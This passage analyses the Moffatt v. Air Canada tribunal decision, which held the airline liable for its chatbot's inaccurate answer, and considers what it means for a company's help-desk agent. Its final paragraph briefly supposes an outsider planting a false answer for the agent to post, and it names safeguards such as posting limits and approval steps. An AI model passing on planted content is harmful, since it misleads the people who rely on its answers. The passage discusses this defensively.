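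Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

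The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, even though the answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A company therefore may not be able to rely on a link or a small notice to excuse its agent's mistakes.

The decision has limited reach because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. It also concerned a customer who had bought a service, while most readers of the help-desk agent's posts are employees, whose claims against the company might depend on quite different law. The decision is therefore most similar to a case where the agent answers a customer directly.

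No one planted the chatbot's false answer in *Moffatt*. If an outsider had, the company could argue that it was a victim too. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that a court might then ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, for example by limiting where the agent could post and requiring approval for announcements. The tribunal didn't say how much care would be enough.
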